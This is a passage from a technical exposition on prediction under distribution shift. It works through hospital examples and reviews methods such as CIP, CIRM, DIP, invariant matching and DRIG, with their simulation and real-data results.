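| A = 1, B = 3 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0 | 2 |
| A = 3, B = 3 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 | 9.5 |
| A = 3, B = 10 | 0.09 | 9.10 | 0 | 10 |

Some of the weights in the fourth column are exactly 0 or 1, although both shifts are limited. Temperature adds information to exposure only through the difference X2 − X1, whose covariance with the part of severity that exposure doesn't explain is 1 + A² + (average of ab). If AB is at least 1 + A², the shifts can make this covariance zero, and temperature then adds nothing. The parent-based predictor is therefore minimax when B is at least A + 1/A, which is 3.33 for A = 3. By the same argument, temperature at face value is minimax when A is at least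 B + 1/B.

### Identical covariates, different outcomes

In the first and third cases, a hospital could estimate the shift from a batch of new patients without knowing how ill they were. In this case, the average of X2 − X1 over the batch gives only the sum a + b. If the limits are 3 and the sum is 6, both shifts must be 3, and the hospital can correct for them. But if the sum is 0, the new covariates look exactly like the training data, even though severity may have risen or fallen by 3.

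No method can then guarantee an error below 9.5, however many new patients it uses:

1. Compare a = 3, b = −3 with a = −3, b = 3. The covariates have the same distribution in both situations, so any method produces the same predictions f.
2. The error is (X1 + NY − f) + a. Averaged over the two situations, its mean square is the mean of (X1 + NY − f)² plus 9.
3. The first part is at least 1/2, the smallest error possible in the undisturbed model.

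The error in the worse of the two situations is therefore at least 9.5. If we replace 3 with t, the bound becomes 1/2 + t². So if both shifts are unlimited, no predictor has a finite worst-case risk, even with unlimited data on the new covariates.

Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, give an example of the same problem with a single covariate. They study domain adaptation, in which an analyst has labelled data from some "source" environments but only covariates from the "target" environment, where the predictor will be used. In their example, the target data follow

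Y = NY + a and X = 2Y + NX + b,

where NY has variance 1 and NX has variance 0.1. The analyst observes that X is normal with mean 3 and variance 4.1. (The paper prints 1.1, which leaves out the factor of 2.) The mean of X is 2a + b, so all of the following interventions fit:

| a | b | Best prediction of Y when X = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the analyst knew which intervention had occurred, the mean squared error would be 0.024, because X is a very precise measurement. Without this knowledge, the analyst doesn't know the measurement's offset, and the safest of the three choices is to predict 0.75 at X = 3, halfway between the extremes, which gives an error of up to 0.59.

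### Yes-or-no outcomes

In the second case, the prevalence of a disease could change, but sick patients kept the same symptoms. Here, both the prevalence and the symptoms of each group can change freely. Let Y be 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, and let p be the predicted probability of disease. We measure the squared error.

1. Suppose an intervention gives sick and healthy people the same distribution of symptoms. The predictions then have the same distribution whether everybody is sick or everybody is healthy.
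2. The squared error is (1 − p)² for a sick patient and p² for a healthy one. The average of the two is 1/4 + (p − 1/2)².
3. At least one of the two situations therefore gives an error of 1/4 or more, and more than 1/4 unless p is always 1/2.

A constant prediction of 1/2 has an error of exactly 1/4 in every situation, so it is the only minimax predictor. With this predictor, every patient's predicted chance of disease is 50%.

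Limiting the prevalence changes the constant prediction but doesn't make the symptoms useful. If prevalence lies between 5% and 30%, the minimax prediction is 30% for everybody, with a worst-case error of 0.21. If it stays at 10%, the minimax prediction is 10% for everybody, with an error of 0.09. Similarly, in the three-variable model with unlimited B, the hospital has to rely on what it knows about the outcome from other sources.

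A hospital would have little use for a system that always answers 50%. The result suggests that the set of interventions is too wide, since a new variant doesn't usually erase the difference between sick and healthy people in every symptom at once.

### One stable effect is enough for a bound

Suppose the clinic also records the pulse from the first case, X3 = Y + N3 with a noise variance of 4, and nothing disturbs the pulse counter. Using X3 itself as the prediction of Y gives a mean squared error of 4, however severity and the thermometers change.

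No predictor has a smaller worst-case risk when both shifts are unlimited. If a and b are independent normal variables with variances A² and B², the smallest possible error is

1/(1/(1 + A²) + 1/(1 + B²) + 1/4),

which approaches 4 as A and B grow. In the first case, the same pulse reading lowered the worst-case error only from 1 to 0.8, because the thermometer was already reliable. Here it makes the difference between a finite and an infinite risk.

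The pulse also helps when the shifts are limited. With A = B = 3, it lowers the risk from 5 to 2.22 for independent shifts, and from 9.5 to 2.81 for shifts that may work against each other.

A stable quantity can be a combination of covariates. Suppose a second thermometer is twice as sensitive and has the same fault, so that it reads 2Y + N4 + b. Subtracting the first reading from the second gives Y + N4 − N2, which doesn't contain b. If the two thermometers were equally sensitive, subtracting would remove both the fault and the severity, leaving a stable but useless quantity.

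Chen and Bühlmann build on such quantities, which they call conditionally invariant components. These are functions of the covariates whose distribution given Y is the same in every source environment and in the target. The assumption that they exist comes from earlier work, and Chen and Bühlmann use it to make the problem solvable. In their linear model, the assumption holds if the differences between the covariate shifts in the source environments leave at least one direction untouched and the target's covariate shift introduces no new direction. If the pulse counter fails for the first time in the new hospital, this violates the second condition, and no one could have predicted it from source data.

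### Finding stable components from several hospitals

An analyst may not know which effects are stable. Suppose three hospitals provide labelled data on exposure, temperature, pulse and breathing rate. Severity follows the same equation in all three, but the offsets of their thermometers and breathing monitors differ from hospital to hospital. These offsets vary independently enough that no fixed combination of the temperature and breathing readings is stable.

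Chen and Bühlmann develop their basic methods for covariates that are all effects of the outcome, so exposure has to be removed first. In this model, that means subtracting it from severity and from each reading. Write R = Y − X1 for the severity that exposure doesn't explain. The adjusted readings are

- temperature: T = R + N2 + b
- breathing rate: S = R + N5 + c
- pulse: P = R + N3

where N2 and N5 have variance 1, N3 has variance 4, and b and c are the hospital's offsets.

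The conditional invariance penalty (CIP) uses only the source data:

1. For each linear predictor, compute the average prediction among patients with the same R, separately for each hospital.
2. Keep only the predictors for which these averages agree across hospitals at every value of R.
3. Among those, choose the predictor with the smallest squared error, averaged over the hospitals.

In practice, the method enforces step 2 with a penalty rather than a strict requirement. The penalty is added to the squared error and grows as the averages move apart, which explains the name.

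In the example, the average given R of a predictor with weights on T, S and P includes b times the weight on T plus c times the weight on S. This sum is the same in all three hospitals only if both weights are zero. CIP therefore selects the pulse, even though its stability is not specified in advance.

But CIP then regresses R on the pulse, which gives a slope of 1/5 because the pulse is noisy. If severity shifts by a in the new hospital, the error is 0.8 + 0.64a². Once a exceeds 2.24, this is larger than the error of 4 from using the unscaled pulse reading as the prediction. Finding a stable effect isn't enough for a worst-case guarantee, because shrinking the reading towards the training average makes the error depend on a again. The shrinkage is weaker if severity also shifts between the source hospitals. If those shifts have mean zero and variance 9, the slope rises to 0.71, and the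 error at a = 3 falls from 6.56 to 2.86.

### Using the unstable effects as well

CIP discards temperature and breathing rate, even though some combination of them might work in the new hospital. An older method, domain invariant projection (DIP), compares the new hospital with one source hospital. It chooses the predictor with the smallest source error among those whose average prediction is the same in both hospitals. If all covariates are effects and only their offsets have changed, requiring equal averages removes the part of the covariates that the change affects.

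If severity has changed too, the condition makes the predictions worse. Average severity has risen by a, but the condition keeps the average prediction the same, so the error includes all of a².

In one of Chen and Bühlmann's examples, the mean of Y falls from 1 in the source to −1 in the target. One covariate falls with it. The other normally rises when Y falls, but a shift in its own equation cancels the rise, so its distribution doesn't change. DIP therefore puts all its weight on this second covariate. Its squared error is 4.07, compared with 0.20 for ordinary regression on the source data and 0.04 for the best possible linear predictor.

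Chen and Bühlmann's new method, conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), first removes the outcome from the comparison:

1. Use CIP to obtain a predictor C, which serves as a stand-in for the outcome.
2. From each covariate, subtract C multiplied by the covariate's covariance with the outcome and divided by C's covariance with the outcome. The remainders no longer respond to a shift in the outcome.
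3. Choose the predictor with the smallest error in one source environment, subject to a condition on the remainders. Their weighted average, with the predictor's own weights, must be the same in the source and the target.

In the example, the remainders are T − P, S − P and 0, none of which contains R. Suppose the new hospital's thermometers read 1 higher than the source hospital's, and its breathing monitors read 1 lower. The condition then requires equal weights on T and S, which makes the two differences cancel. The weights would still have to be equal if severity had risen by 10, because the remainders don't depend on severity.

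Under this condition, least squares gives weights of 4/13 on T, 4/13 on S and 1/13 on P. The error is 0.31 + 0.095a².

| Mean squared error when severity shifts by a | a = 0 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIP | 0.31 | 9.83 | 100.98 |
| CIP | 0.80 | 6.56 | 64.80 |
| CIRM | 0.31 | 1.16 | 9.77 |
| Pulse at face value | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CIRM's weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

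The weights in the last row are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Rescaling turns CIRM's regression into an inverted-effect predictor based on the same combination of readings, so its error no longer depends on a. If severity hasn't shifted, rescaling increases the error by 0.13.

The general guarantee has the same form as the example. Let v be the variance of the outcome's noise and d the difference between the outcome's shift in the target and in the source environment. Let k measure how informative the usable effects are. With independent noise and no unusable combinations, k is the sum of each effect's squared coefficient divided by its noise variance. CIRM's target error is

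v/(1 + vk) + d²/(1 + vk)².

In the example, v is 1 and k is 2.25. DIP has a similar first term, but its second term is d² without the divisor. CIRM therefore reduces the damage from a shift in the outcome, and almost eliminates that damage when there are many precise effects. Chen and Bühlmann prove that some dependence on d is unavoidable without further assumptions, because the stable components might contain no information about the outcome, like the difference between the readings of two equally sensitive thermometers. They also describe ways to remove the dependence that increase the error slightly.

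### Simulations, digits and product reviews

Chen and Bühlmann tested their methods on simulated data with 20 covariates, all effects of the outcome, and 14 source environments. The outcome shifted in the target, and ten of the covariates were never shifted directly. They used a version of CIRM that combines the predictors from all source environments and gives more weight to those with a low source error. It did better than a regression on the pooled source data in about 95 of 100 simulations, but in only 64 when every covariate could be shifted directly.

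It also won only 64 times when some covariates were causes of the outcome. Matching averages makes no sense for a cause, because a real change in exposure should change the predictions. When the researchers specified which covariates were causes and applied the method to residuals, as in the hospital example, it won 96 times. They leave open what to do when the causes are unknown. Du and Xiang also point out that the theory covers only shifts of the outcome, and that the evidence for changes in noise variance comes from simulations.

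The method must also match the kind of change. When the covariates' noise changed in scale but not in mean, comparing averages did no better than the pooled regression. Versions that compared standard deviations and quantiles, or whole distributions, improved on it.

In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers covered part of each image with a white patch, whose shape and position differed between eleven source environments and the target. They also removed 80% of the target images for six of the ten digits, which changed the outcome's distribution too. CIRM classified more target images correctly than ordinary training on the pooled sources, while DIP classified fewer. The same was true when they rotated the images instead. These changes don't follow the linear model, so the theory seems to be useful somewhat beyond its assumptions. Still, the researchers designed the changes themselves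 and knew that the target rotation also occurred among the sources.

The results were less encouraging in the most realistic test, which was to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its words, with 14 product categories as sources and another as the target. Nobody knows the causal structure of this problem or what changes between categories. CIP, CIRM and DIP generally failed to beat the pooled regression, with one exception among the target categories shown. When the researchers used 20 to 60 labelled target reviews to choose among the four methods, the chosen method was never worse than the pooled regression and sometimes better. A few labels from the new environment may therefore help more than a sophisticated method whose assumptions nobody can check.

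### When the source of the data is recorded

CIP requires the average prediction given the outcome to be the same in every environment. A stronger requirement is that the whole distribution of predictions given the outcome be the same. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this stronger requirement to texts from several sources, such as clinical notes from two hospitals.

Let Z be the source of a note and Y whether the note mentions drug abuse. The source affects both the wording and the frequency of such mentions. The researchers call a change in the frequency within each source "provenance shift". It can occur when one hospital stops selecting high-risk patients for its records. Notes that mention drug abuse then come from a different mix of hospitals, so their wording also changes. Both the prevalence of the outcome and the distribution of the covariates given the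 outcome can change, but only through a factor recorded in the training data.

Suppose each hospital supplies half the notes, and drug abuse appears in 20% of the notes from one and 80% of those from the other. A classifier that relies only on each hospital's writing style is right 80% of the time. If the two frequencies swap, it is right only 20% of the time, although half of all notes still mention drug abuse.

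Suppose the prediction f(X) is independent of Z given Y. Predictions then have the same distribution at every hospital among notes that mention drug abuse, and likewise among notes that don't. The average loss in each of these two groups therefore doesn't depend on the mix of hospitals, and the overall risk can change only if P(Y) changes. This is label shift, so the methods from the second case apply. In the swap, P(Y) stays the same, so the risk does too.

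Tan and colleagues restate a 2021 result by Victor Veitch and others that leads to a method for obtaining such predictors. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if its output would be the same had the note come from another source. When the outcome causes the text, every such predictor is independent of Z given Y. Nobody can observe the same note written in another hospital, but an analyst can check this independence in labelled data. The independence is necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can pass the check without being counterfactually invariant.

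Requiring predictions to be independent of Z without conditioning on Y would be a mistake here, because it would rule out even a perfect classifier. In the example, such a classifier flags 20% of the notes from one hospital and 80% from the other. But if the text instead causes the label, and an unrecorded variable affects both the label and the source, Tan and colleagues recommend unconditional independence.

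The toolkit lets users simulate provenance shifts of different strengths and compare methods for dealing with them. The main tests covered drug abuse in clinical notes, deaths in hospital and hate speech, each with data from two sources. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test the ratio was reversed. The researchers kept each label and each source at half of the data overall. They measured each classifier's accuracy in the group where it did worst.

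| Worst-group accuracy after the reversal | Drug abuse | Hospital deaths | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Repeating examples to balance the data | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Discarding examples to balance the data | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial training, given the label | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Both balancing methods make the label independent of the source in the training data, so recognising the source does not help a classifier predict the label. They did better on average than every other method tested. Adversarial training given the label targets the independence in the theory more directly. It trains the network so that a second network cannot predict the source from the first network's internal features and the label. On average, this method did no better than ordinary training.

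Even the balanced classifiers got only 47% right in the worst group for hospital deaths, which is worse than a coin toss. Balancing removes one reason for a classifier to use the source but doesn't make its predictions independent of the source. The tests also held P(Y) fixed, so they don't show how well a label-shift correction would work on the resulting predictions. And the method needs training data that includes both sources and records which one each example came from, so it doesn't protect against a third hospital with a different style.

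## Fifth case: changed coefficients recovered from unlabelled data

A new variant might change how strongly exposure affects severity, instead of adding the same amount to every patient's severity. The coefficient on exposure in Y's equation then changes. The inverted-effect predictor from the first case is still safe, but it wastes the information in exposure.

Du and Xiang found a way to use exposure again without new diagnoses. If exposure now raises severity more, and severity raises temperature, then exposure also raises temperature more. The hospital can measure this change from the covariates alone. Du and Xiang call the relation that makes this possible the invariant matching property.

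### The example

The first case mentioned their example briefly. With their variable names, it is:

- Y = a·X1 + X2 + NY
- X3 = Y + X1 + N3

Here X1 and X2 both cause Y, and Y causes X3. X1, X2 and the two noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, X1 could be exposure, X2 age and X3 temperature, which exposure also raises directly. The coefficient a differs between environments.

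When Y's equation and noise are the same everywhere, the parents of Y are a stable set of covariates, and *What Environment Invariance Identifies* proves that the set stays stable if one adds any covariates that are not effects of Y. In this example, no set is stable, because raising a from 1 to 3 changes the distribution of Y given each of the eight subsets of X1, X2 and X3, including the empty one.

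The best prediction nevertheless has a stable form:

1. Write P = a·X1 + X2 for the part of severity that its causes explain. Given X1 and X2, Y has mean P and variance 1.
2. The difference X3 − X1 = Y + N3 measures Y with noise of variance 1. The two sources of information are equally precise, so the best prediction from all three covariates is their average, (P + X3 − X1)/2.
3. P contains the unknown a. But X3 = P + X1 + NY + N3, so the regression of X3 on X1 and X2 is M = P + X1 = (1 + a)·X1 + X2.
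4. Therefore P = M − X1, and substituting this into step 2 gives

best prediction of Y = M/2 − X1 + X3/2.

The coefficients 1/2, −1 and 1/2 do not depend on a, so the hospital can learn them once from old patients with known severity. It then estimates M from the new patients' covariates.

Suppose the other predictors come from training data with a = 1. The parent-based predictor is then X1 + X2, and the regression on all covariates is (X2 + X3)/2.

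| Predictor of Y | Squared error for any a | a = 1 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2 (parents) | 1 + (a − 1)² | 1 | 5 | 82 |
| (X2 + X3)/2 (all covariates) | 1/2 + (a − 1)²/4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20.75 |
| X3 − X1 (inverted effect) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M/2 − X1 + X3/2 (matching) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a = 3, M is 4·X1 + X2, so matching predicts X1 + X2/2 + X3/2. An analyst who knew the new coefficient would use the same formula.

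### Adaptation instead of a guarantee

The last row of the table is consistent with the first case, where the inverted-effect predictor was minimax among predictors chosen in advance. Matching isn't one of those predictors, because M changes with the environment and the hospital has to estimate it from a batch of new patients before making a prediction.

The prediction error depends on the size of the batch. If the hospital knows the three fixed coefficients and regresses X3 on X1 and X2 without a constant term among n new patients, the mean squared error over those patients is 1/2 + 1/n, or 0.55 for 20 patients. With two patients, the regression fits their temperatures perfectly, so M equals X3 and the prediction becomes X3 − X1, which has an error of 1. With one patient, the regression has no unique solution, so the hospital has to use X3 − X1 as well.

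Du and Xiang prove that the general method's error converges to the error of the exact relation as the amount of data grows. The speed of convergence depends on the number of test inputs and, because the method fits separate regressions in each training environment, on the size of the smallest one.

### Why the training data need two environments

In the training environment with a = 1, M is 2·X1 + X2. Since M is an exact linear function of X1 and X2, regression cannot determine their three coefficients uniquely. Let λ be the coefficient on M. Every value of λ gives the same predictions at a = 1 if X1 gets the coefficient −2λ and X2 gets 1/2 − λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary regression on all covariates, and λ = 1/2 gives matching. At a = 3, however, their errors are 1.5 and 0.5, respectively.

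A second training environment with a = 2 resolves the ambiguity. Between the two environments, the coefficient on X1 in the best prediction of Y rises from 0 to 1/2, while its coefficient in M rises from 2 to 3. The ratio of these changes is λ, so λ = 1/2. Du and Xiang prove that two environments are enough in general, as long as the regression producing M differs between them. If it differs only slightly, the estimate of λ is poor because it is a ratio of two small, noisy differences.

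Ordinary regression also benefits from varied training data, though less. If half the training patients come from an environment with a = 0 and half from one with a = 2, a pooled regression on all covariates relies more on X3. Its error at a = 3 falls from 1.5 to 1, but its error at a = 10 is still 9.56.

The coefficients in the matching relation must also stay the same in the new environment. In an earlier version of the work, Du and Xiang argue that a parameter that shows no sign of changing across diverse training environments will probably not change later. This is plausible, but two or three hospitals are not a very diverse set of environments.

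### Why an effect must stay as it was

If none of the covariates is an effect of Y, their distribution is the same for every a, so new inputs contain no information about a. Du and Xiang therefore require Y to have at least one child.

The equation of that child must not change either. Suppose a stays at 1, but the coefficient of X1 in the equation for X3 rises from 1 to 3. In terms of the causes, X3 is then 4·X1 + X2 + NY + N3, as if a had risen to 3. The covariates have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no method can tell them apart without outcomes. Matching treats the change as a change in a and has a squared error of 4.5, compared with 1 for the parent-based predictor, which is right in this situation.

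Faulty thermometers also cause a larger error than the coefficient of 1/2 on X3 alone would produce. If they read b too high and the regressions include a constant, X3 and M both rise by b. Each has a coefficient of 1/2, so the prediction is off by b. Matching therefore depends on a stable effect as heavily as the inverted-effect predictor does.

When the covariates and outcome can both change, Du and Xiang assume that Y has an unaltered child that is not a descendant of an altered child, because, as in the third case, an effect downstream of an altered one cannot be used instead.

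The relation can still hold when other parts of the system change. In the example, it holds if the mean or variance of X1 or X2 changes, because M is the regression given these variables.

### Which regressions carry the trace

The covariate that one regresses on the others need not be an effect of Y. In the example, regressing X2 on X1 and X3 gives M′ = (X3 − (1 + a)·X1)/3, and

best prediction of Y = −X1 + X2/2 + X3 − (3/2)·M′.

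This predicts the same values as the first relation but is more fragile, since it fails if the mean or variance of X2 changes.

Regressing X1 on X2 and X3 doesn't determine a. The coefficient on X3 is (a + 1)/((a + 1)² + 2), and the coefficient on X2 is its negative. The formula gives 1/3 at both a = 0 and a = 1, so this regression cannot distinguish between those two values.

If only Y's coefficients change, Du and Xiang require the predictors to include every parent of Y whose coefficient changes, and the regressed covariate must not be one of these parents. Even then, the changes can cancel out of the regression by coincidence. Suppose Y = a·X1 + NY has two effects, X3 = Y + N3 and X4 = Y + X3 + N4, and all noise has variance 1. The regression of X3 on X1 and X4 is then X4/2 for every a. Du and Xiang show that this happens only if the coefficients satisfy an exact equation, which is unlikely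 in practice.

In general, the matching property holds for a covariate k and two sets of covariates R and S if

best linear prediction of Y from S = λ·(best linear prediction of X_k from R) + a fixed linear function of the covariates,

with the same λ and the same linear function in every environment. Because the definition uses best linear predictions, it doesn't require normal noise.

### What a change in the outcome's noise takes away

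Now let NY have variance v instead of 1. Given X1 and X2, the outcome has variance v, so the best prediction gives X3 − X1 a weight of v/(1 + v) and P a weight of 1/(1 + v). These weights change with v, so the relation with fixed coefficients no longer gives the best prediction.

The weaker relation M − X1 = P still holds, so an analyst can still use unlabelled data to find the right prediction of Y from its parents, but that prediction has an error of v. With v = 9, its error is 9 and the original matching relation's is 2.5, the same errors that the parent-based predictor and the average had in the first case. The inverted-effect predictor still has an error of 1, close to the 0.9 of the best combination, and it doesn't need a batch of new patients. In this example, an analyst could also recover v if N3 keeps its variance of 1, because X3 then varies around M with variance v + 1, but Du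 and Xiang's linear relation doesn't use that variance.

For larger models, they prove that a relation of the weaker kind exists if only Y's equation changes and Y has a child that is not a descendant of any other child of Y. The regression for that child must leave out all other effects of Y.

### Searching for the relations

An analyst who doesn't know the causal graph has to find suitable choices of k, R and S from data. Du and Xiang's algorithm tries all of them, with R always a subset of S:

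1. In each training environment, regress Y on the covariates in S, and X_k on those in R.
2. Pool the environments and regress the fitted values of Y on the covariates in S and the fitted values of X_k. This gives λ and the other fixed coefficients.
3. Keep the choice if the relation fits the fitted values almost perfectly. In a stricter version, keep it if the errors in predicting Y itself have the same mean and variance in every environment.
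4. Among the choices kept, discard those that predict Y poorly.
5. In the new environment, regress X_k on R without using outcomes, apply the fixed coefficients, and average the predictions over the remaining choices.

Step 4 is necessary because a useless relation can pass step 3. If Y is independent of S, and X_k is independent of R, both sets of fitted values are constant and match perfectly.

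With d covariates, there are d·(2·3^(d−1) − 2^d) choices to try. This is 30 for the three covariates in the example, about 383,000 for 10 and 143 million for 15. Du and Xiang consider the full search impractical from about 15 covariates, and suggest selecting covariates beforehand or using existing knowledge of the causal graph. The search for a stable set of covariates has the same problem to a lesser degree, with 2^d subsets to try. Kühne and colleagues call that number prohibitive even for moderate d, and suggest screening first with a penalised regression.

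Du and Xiang (2023), in *Generalized Invariant Matching Property via LASSO*, replace the one-by-one search with a single regression for the case where only Y's equation changes. They first compute every regression of one covariate on a set of others, separately in each environment. The fitted values, which they call prediction modules, become additional covariates. The method then chooses coefficients θ for the modules Z and ζ for the original covariates X to minimise

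‖Y − Zθ − Xζ‖² + ρ·(sum of the absolute values of θ).

This is a variant of the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The penalty applies only to the modules, so with a very large ρ the method reduces to ordinary regression on X. With a smaller ρ, it can combine several matching relations and give each its own weight, while the original algorithm averages them with equal weights.

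The number of modules is d·(2^(d−1) − 1), which still grows exponentially with the number of covariates, d. For eight covariates it is 1,016, compared with 32,944 choices in the full search. If the covariates' equations change too, the researchers expect that a penalty favouring few modules will not be enough.

In another variant, the environment changes continuously, for example over time, so each environment has only one observation. Du and Xiang then estimate the changing coefficients as smooth functions, using observations from neighbouring environments. This requires knowing which parents have changing coefficients, so the algorithm also has to search over the possible sets of such parents.

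### Simulations

Du and Xiang tested the original algorithm on random linear models with eight covariates and an outcome that had at least one parent and one child. They used 500 datasets, each with five training and five test environments of 300 observations. The coefficients and means changed randomly by up to 2 in either direction in the training environments and by up to 10 in the test environments.

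They compared matching with least squares, anchor regression (which protects against limited shifts) and stabilised regression (which averages regressions on covariate sets that appear stable). When only covariates changed, the stricter version of matching performed about as well as stabilised regression. When only Y's equation changed, neither anchor regression nor stabilised regression improved on least squares, but matching had lower errors. Its advantage was large when Y and four covariates changed together.

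The comparison favours matching because the data follow its assumptions and because it uses 300 unlabelled observations from each test environment, which these three other methods don't. The researchers also tried methods that do use the unlabelled observations, including the domain invariant projection from the fourth case, but report only that these were less competitive.

The algorithm often predicted well without satisfying the theory's conditions. When only Y's equation changed, an average of just 75% of the relations the algorithm selected had a set R that contained every parent with a changing coefficient. Du and Xiang point out that the conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, that some changes were too small to detect, and that averaging dilutes the effect of bad relations.

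Less varied training data increased matching's errors only slightly. In simulations for the earlier version, Du and Xiang reduced the number of training environments from five to two and, in a separate test, halved the range of the coefficient changes. Matching's median error stayed below that of the competing methods.

A harder test changed every variable, including the noise variances, except for one effect of Y, and then gradually changed that effect too. When this last change was mild, the median error barely moved, but the spread of the errors grew rapidly. An analyst who wrongly assumes that an effect is stable may therefore predict well by luck or very badly.

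In tests, the lasso variant performed about as well as the original algorithm on data that followed the linear model. It did better than the original when Du and Xiang added measurement error or made Y a moderately nonlinear function of its causes. Larger measurement errors made every version worse, and the lasso variant's advantage could disappear when the relation was strongly nonlinear.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

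In *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data*, Goddard, Du and Xiang (2024) extend matching to binary outcomes. They estimate prevalence from the average of a stable effect, as in the first two cases, but separately for each kind of patient. Suppose that, among patients of a certain age and exposure, the healthy have an average temperature of 37 degrees and the sick 39. If new patients of the same age and exposure average 37.5 degrees, a quarter of them must be sick.

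Disease can arise in entirely different ways in different environments, because this calculation doesn't involve Y's equation. The effect's noise can also change, provided its mean stays at zero. The effect's average value given disease status and its other causes has to stay the same. The calculation uses the average temperature of similar patients rather than the patient's own, so it leaves out some information that the linear version uses.

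The researchers tried the method on 1994 US census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained it on people without a college degree and tested it on graduates. They split the training data by one characteristic at a time to obtain two training environments. They also trained it to predict whether mushrooms were edible, using mushrooms from grass and urban habitats, and tested it on mushrooms from meadows or paths.

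| Accuracy | Matching, linear | Matching, flexible curves | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, split by birth in the US | 85.0% | 84.9% | 78.2% |
| Census, split by white or not | 85.0% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Census, split by overtime work | 68.4% | 59.1% | 77.0% |
| Mushrooms in meadows | 76.0% | 87.5% | 46.2% |
| Mushrooms on paths | 88.1% | 90.9% | 11.8% |

All three census rows use the same people as training data, so matching's accuracy depends heavily on how the analyst divides them into environments. With the overtime split, matching did worse than logistic regression, and an analyst without labelled graduates couldn't have known this in advance. The mushroom results look dramatic partly because logistic regression was so often wrong. On paths, reversing all of logistic regression's predictions would have been 88.2% accurate, about the same as linear matching.

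### Finding the causes of the outcome

Changes in Y's equation can also help identify its parents. A regression that omits a parent whose coefficient changes cannot fully capture the change. In the example, the regression of X3 on X2 alone is X2 for every a, so no matching relation can use it. Du, Xiang and Soloveychik (2023) prove in *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* that, under certain conditions, if the coefficients of all Y's parents change, every matching relation must include all the parents in R. They therefore count how often each covariate appears in R among the relations the algorithm finds, and take the most frequent ones as the parents.

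In simulations where only Y's equation changed, every true parent received more votes than any other covariate in about 80% of datasets. The invariant causal prediction method of Peters and colleagues, which requires Y's equation to stay the same, never identified the exact set of parents. It selected at least one covariate that wasn't a parent in 69.5% of datasets.

Du and colleagues also used measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in cells, where biologists know most of the causal graph. One protein, MEK1/2, met the assumptions for Y, and its known parent is Raf. Raf received the most votes with 200 to 600 observations per environment but, oddly, not with 700. With 200, it appeared in only 46% of the relations, although in theory it should appear in all of them. This is modest support, and it comes from a single target.

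### COVID-19 in American cities and counties

The most realistic test of the original method used COVID-19 records for the 214 days from March to September 2020. Du and Xiang predicted the number of cases from 12 covariates that changed over time, such as temperature, social distancing and the number of tests. The training environments were Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Phoenix. The eight test areas were mostly in the eastern United States, and Du and Xiang split them into two groups at a threshold of 50,000 total cases.

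The table gives squared errors, with cases measured in thousands. CIP is the conditional invariance penalty from the fourth case.

| Test area (total cases) | Matching | Least squares | Stabilised regression | CIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore (18,000) | 0.129 | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.018 |
| Boston (26,000) | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Philadelphia (32,000) | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.097 | 0.035 |
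| Manhattan (34,000) | 0.161 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.354 |
| *Average, fewer cases* | 0.117 | 0.168 | 0.149 | 0.107 |
| Queens (73,000) | 0.113 | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| Houston (143,000) | 1.088 | 1.204 | 1.167 | 1.371 |
| Chicago (146,000) | 0.369 | 0.449 | 0.410 | 0.456 |
| Miami (171,000) | 0.453 | 0.462 | 0.403 | 0.601 |
| *Average, more cases* | 0.506 | 0.554 | 0.523 | 0.624 |

Matching had a lower average error than least squares in both groups, but its error was higher in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Queens. Without Manhattan, matching would have the higher average error in the first group, at 0.102 compared with 0.088 for least squares.

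CIP had a lower average error than matching in the first group and the lowest error of any method in four of the eight areas, but it did much worse in Houston and Miami. Matching had the lowest error only in Manhattan and Houston, so its main strength in this study was avoiding the largest errors. Eight areas are too few to show whether this would hold elsewhere.

Stabilised regression found no set of covariates that gave stable predictions across the five training cities at the 5% significance level. Du and Xiang conclude that the usual assumption that the outcome equation stays unchanged probably fails here, which is the case they designed matching for. However, the stricter version of matching found no acceptable relation either, so the results in the table come from the version that doesn't check whether the prediction errors have a stable mean and variance. One possible reason is that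 the noise in case numbers differed between cities. Matching could then still have tracked the changed coefficients, but its fixed weights would no longer have been the best.

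## Sixth case: limited shifts learned from several environments

The first, third and fourth cases gave the best weights on exposure and temperature for shifts up to a known limit. A hospital rarely knows that limit, or even which equations will shift. But if it has labelled data from several places or years, it can see how the equations have shifted so far and plan for larger shifts of the same kind.

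Shen and colleagues turn this idea into a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It allows shifts in the outcome's equation as well as in the equations of covariates and hidden variables, and the analyst doesn't need to know the causal graph.

### The objective

Let R_e(b) be the mean squared error, in environment e, of the linear predictor with coefficients b. Environment 0 is the reference, where the variables are least disturbed. Each environment has a weight ω_e, and the weights sum to 1. DRIG chooses the b that minimises

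R_0(b) + γ·Σ ω_e·(R_e(b) − R_0(b)).

The first term is the error under reference conditions, and the sum is the average extra error in the other environments. The number γ sets the weight of the extra error. With γ = 0, DRIG is ordinary regression on the reference environment, and with γ = 1 it is regression on the pooled data. Values above 1 are meant for larger differences than those in the training data.

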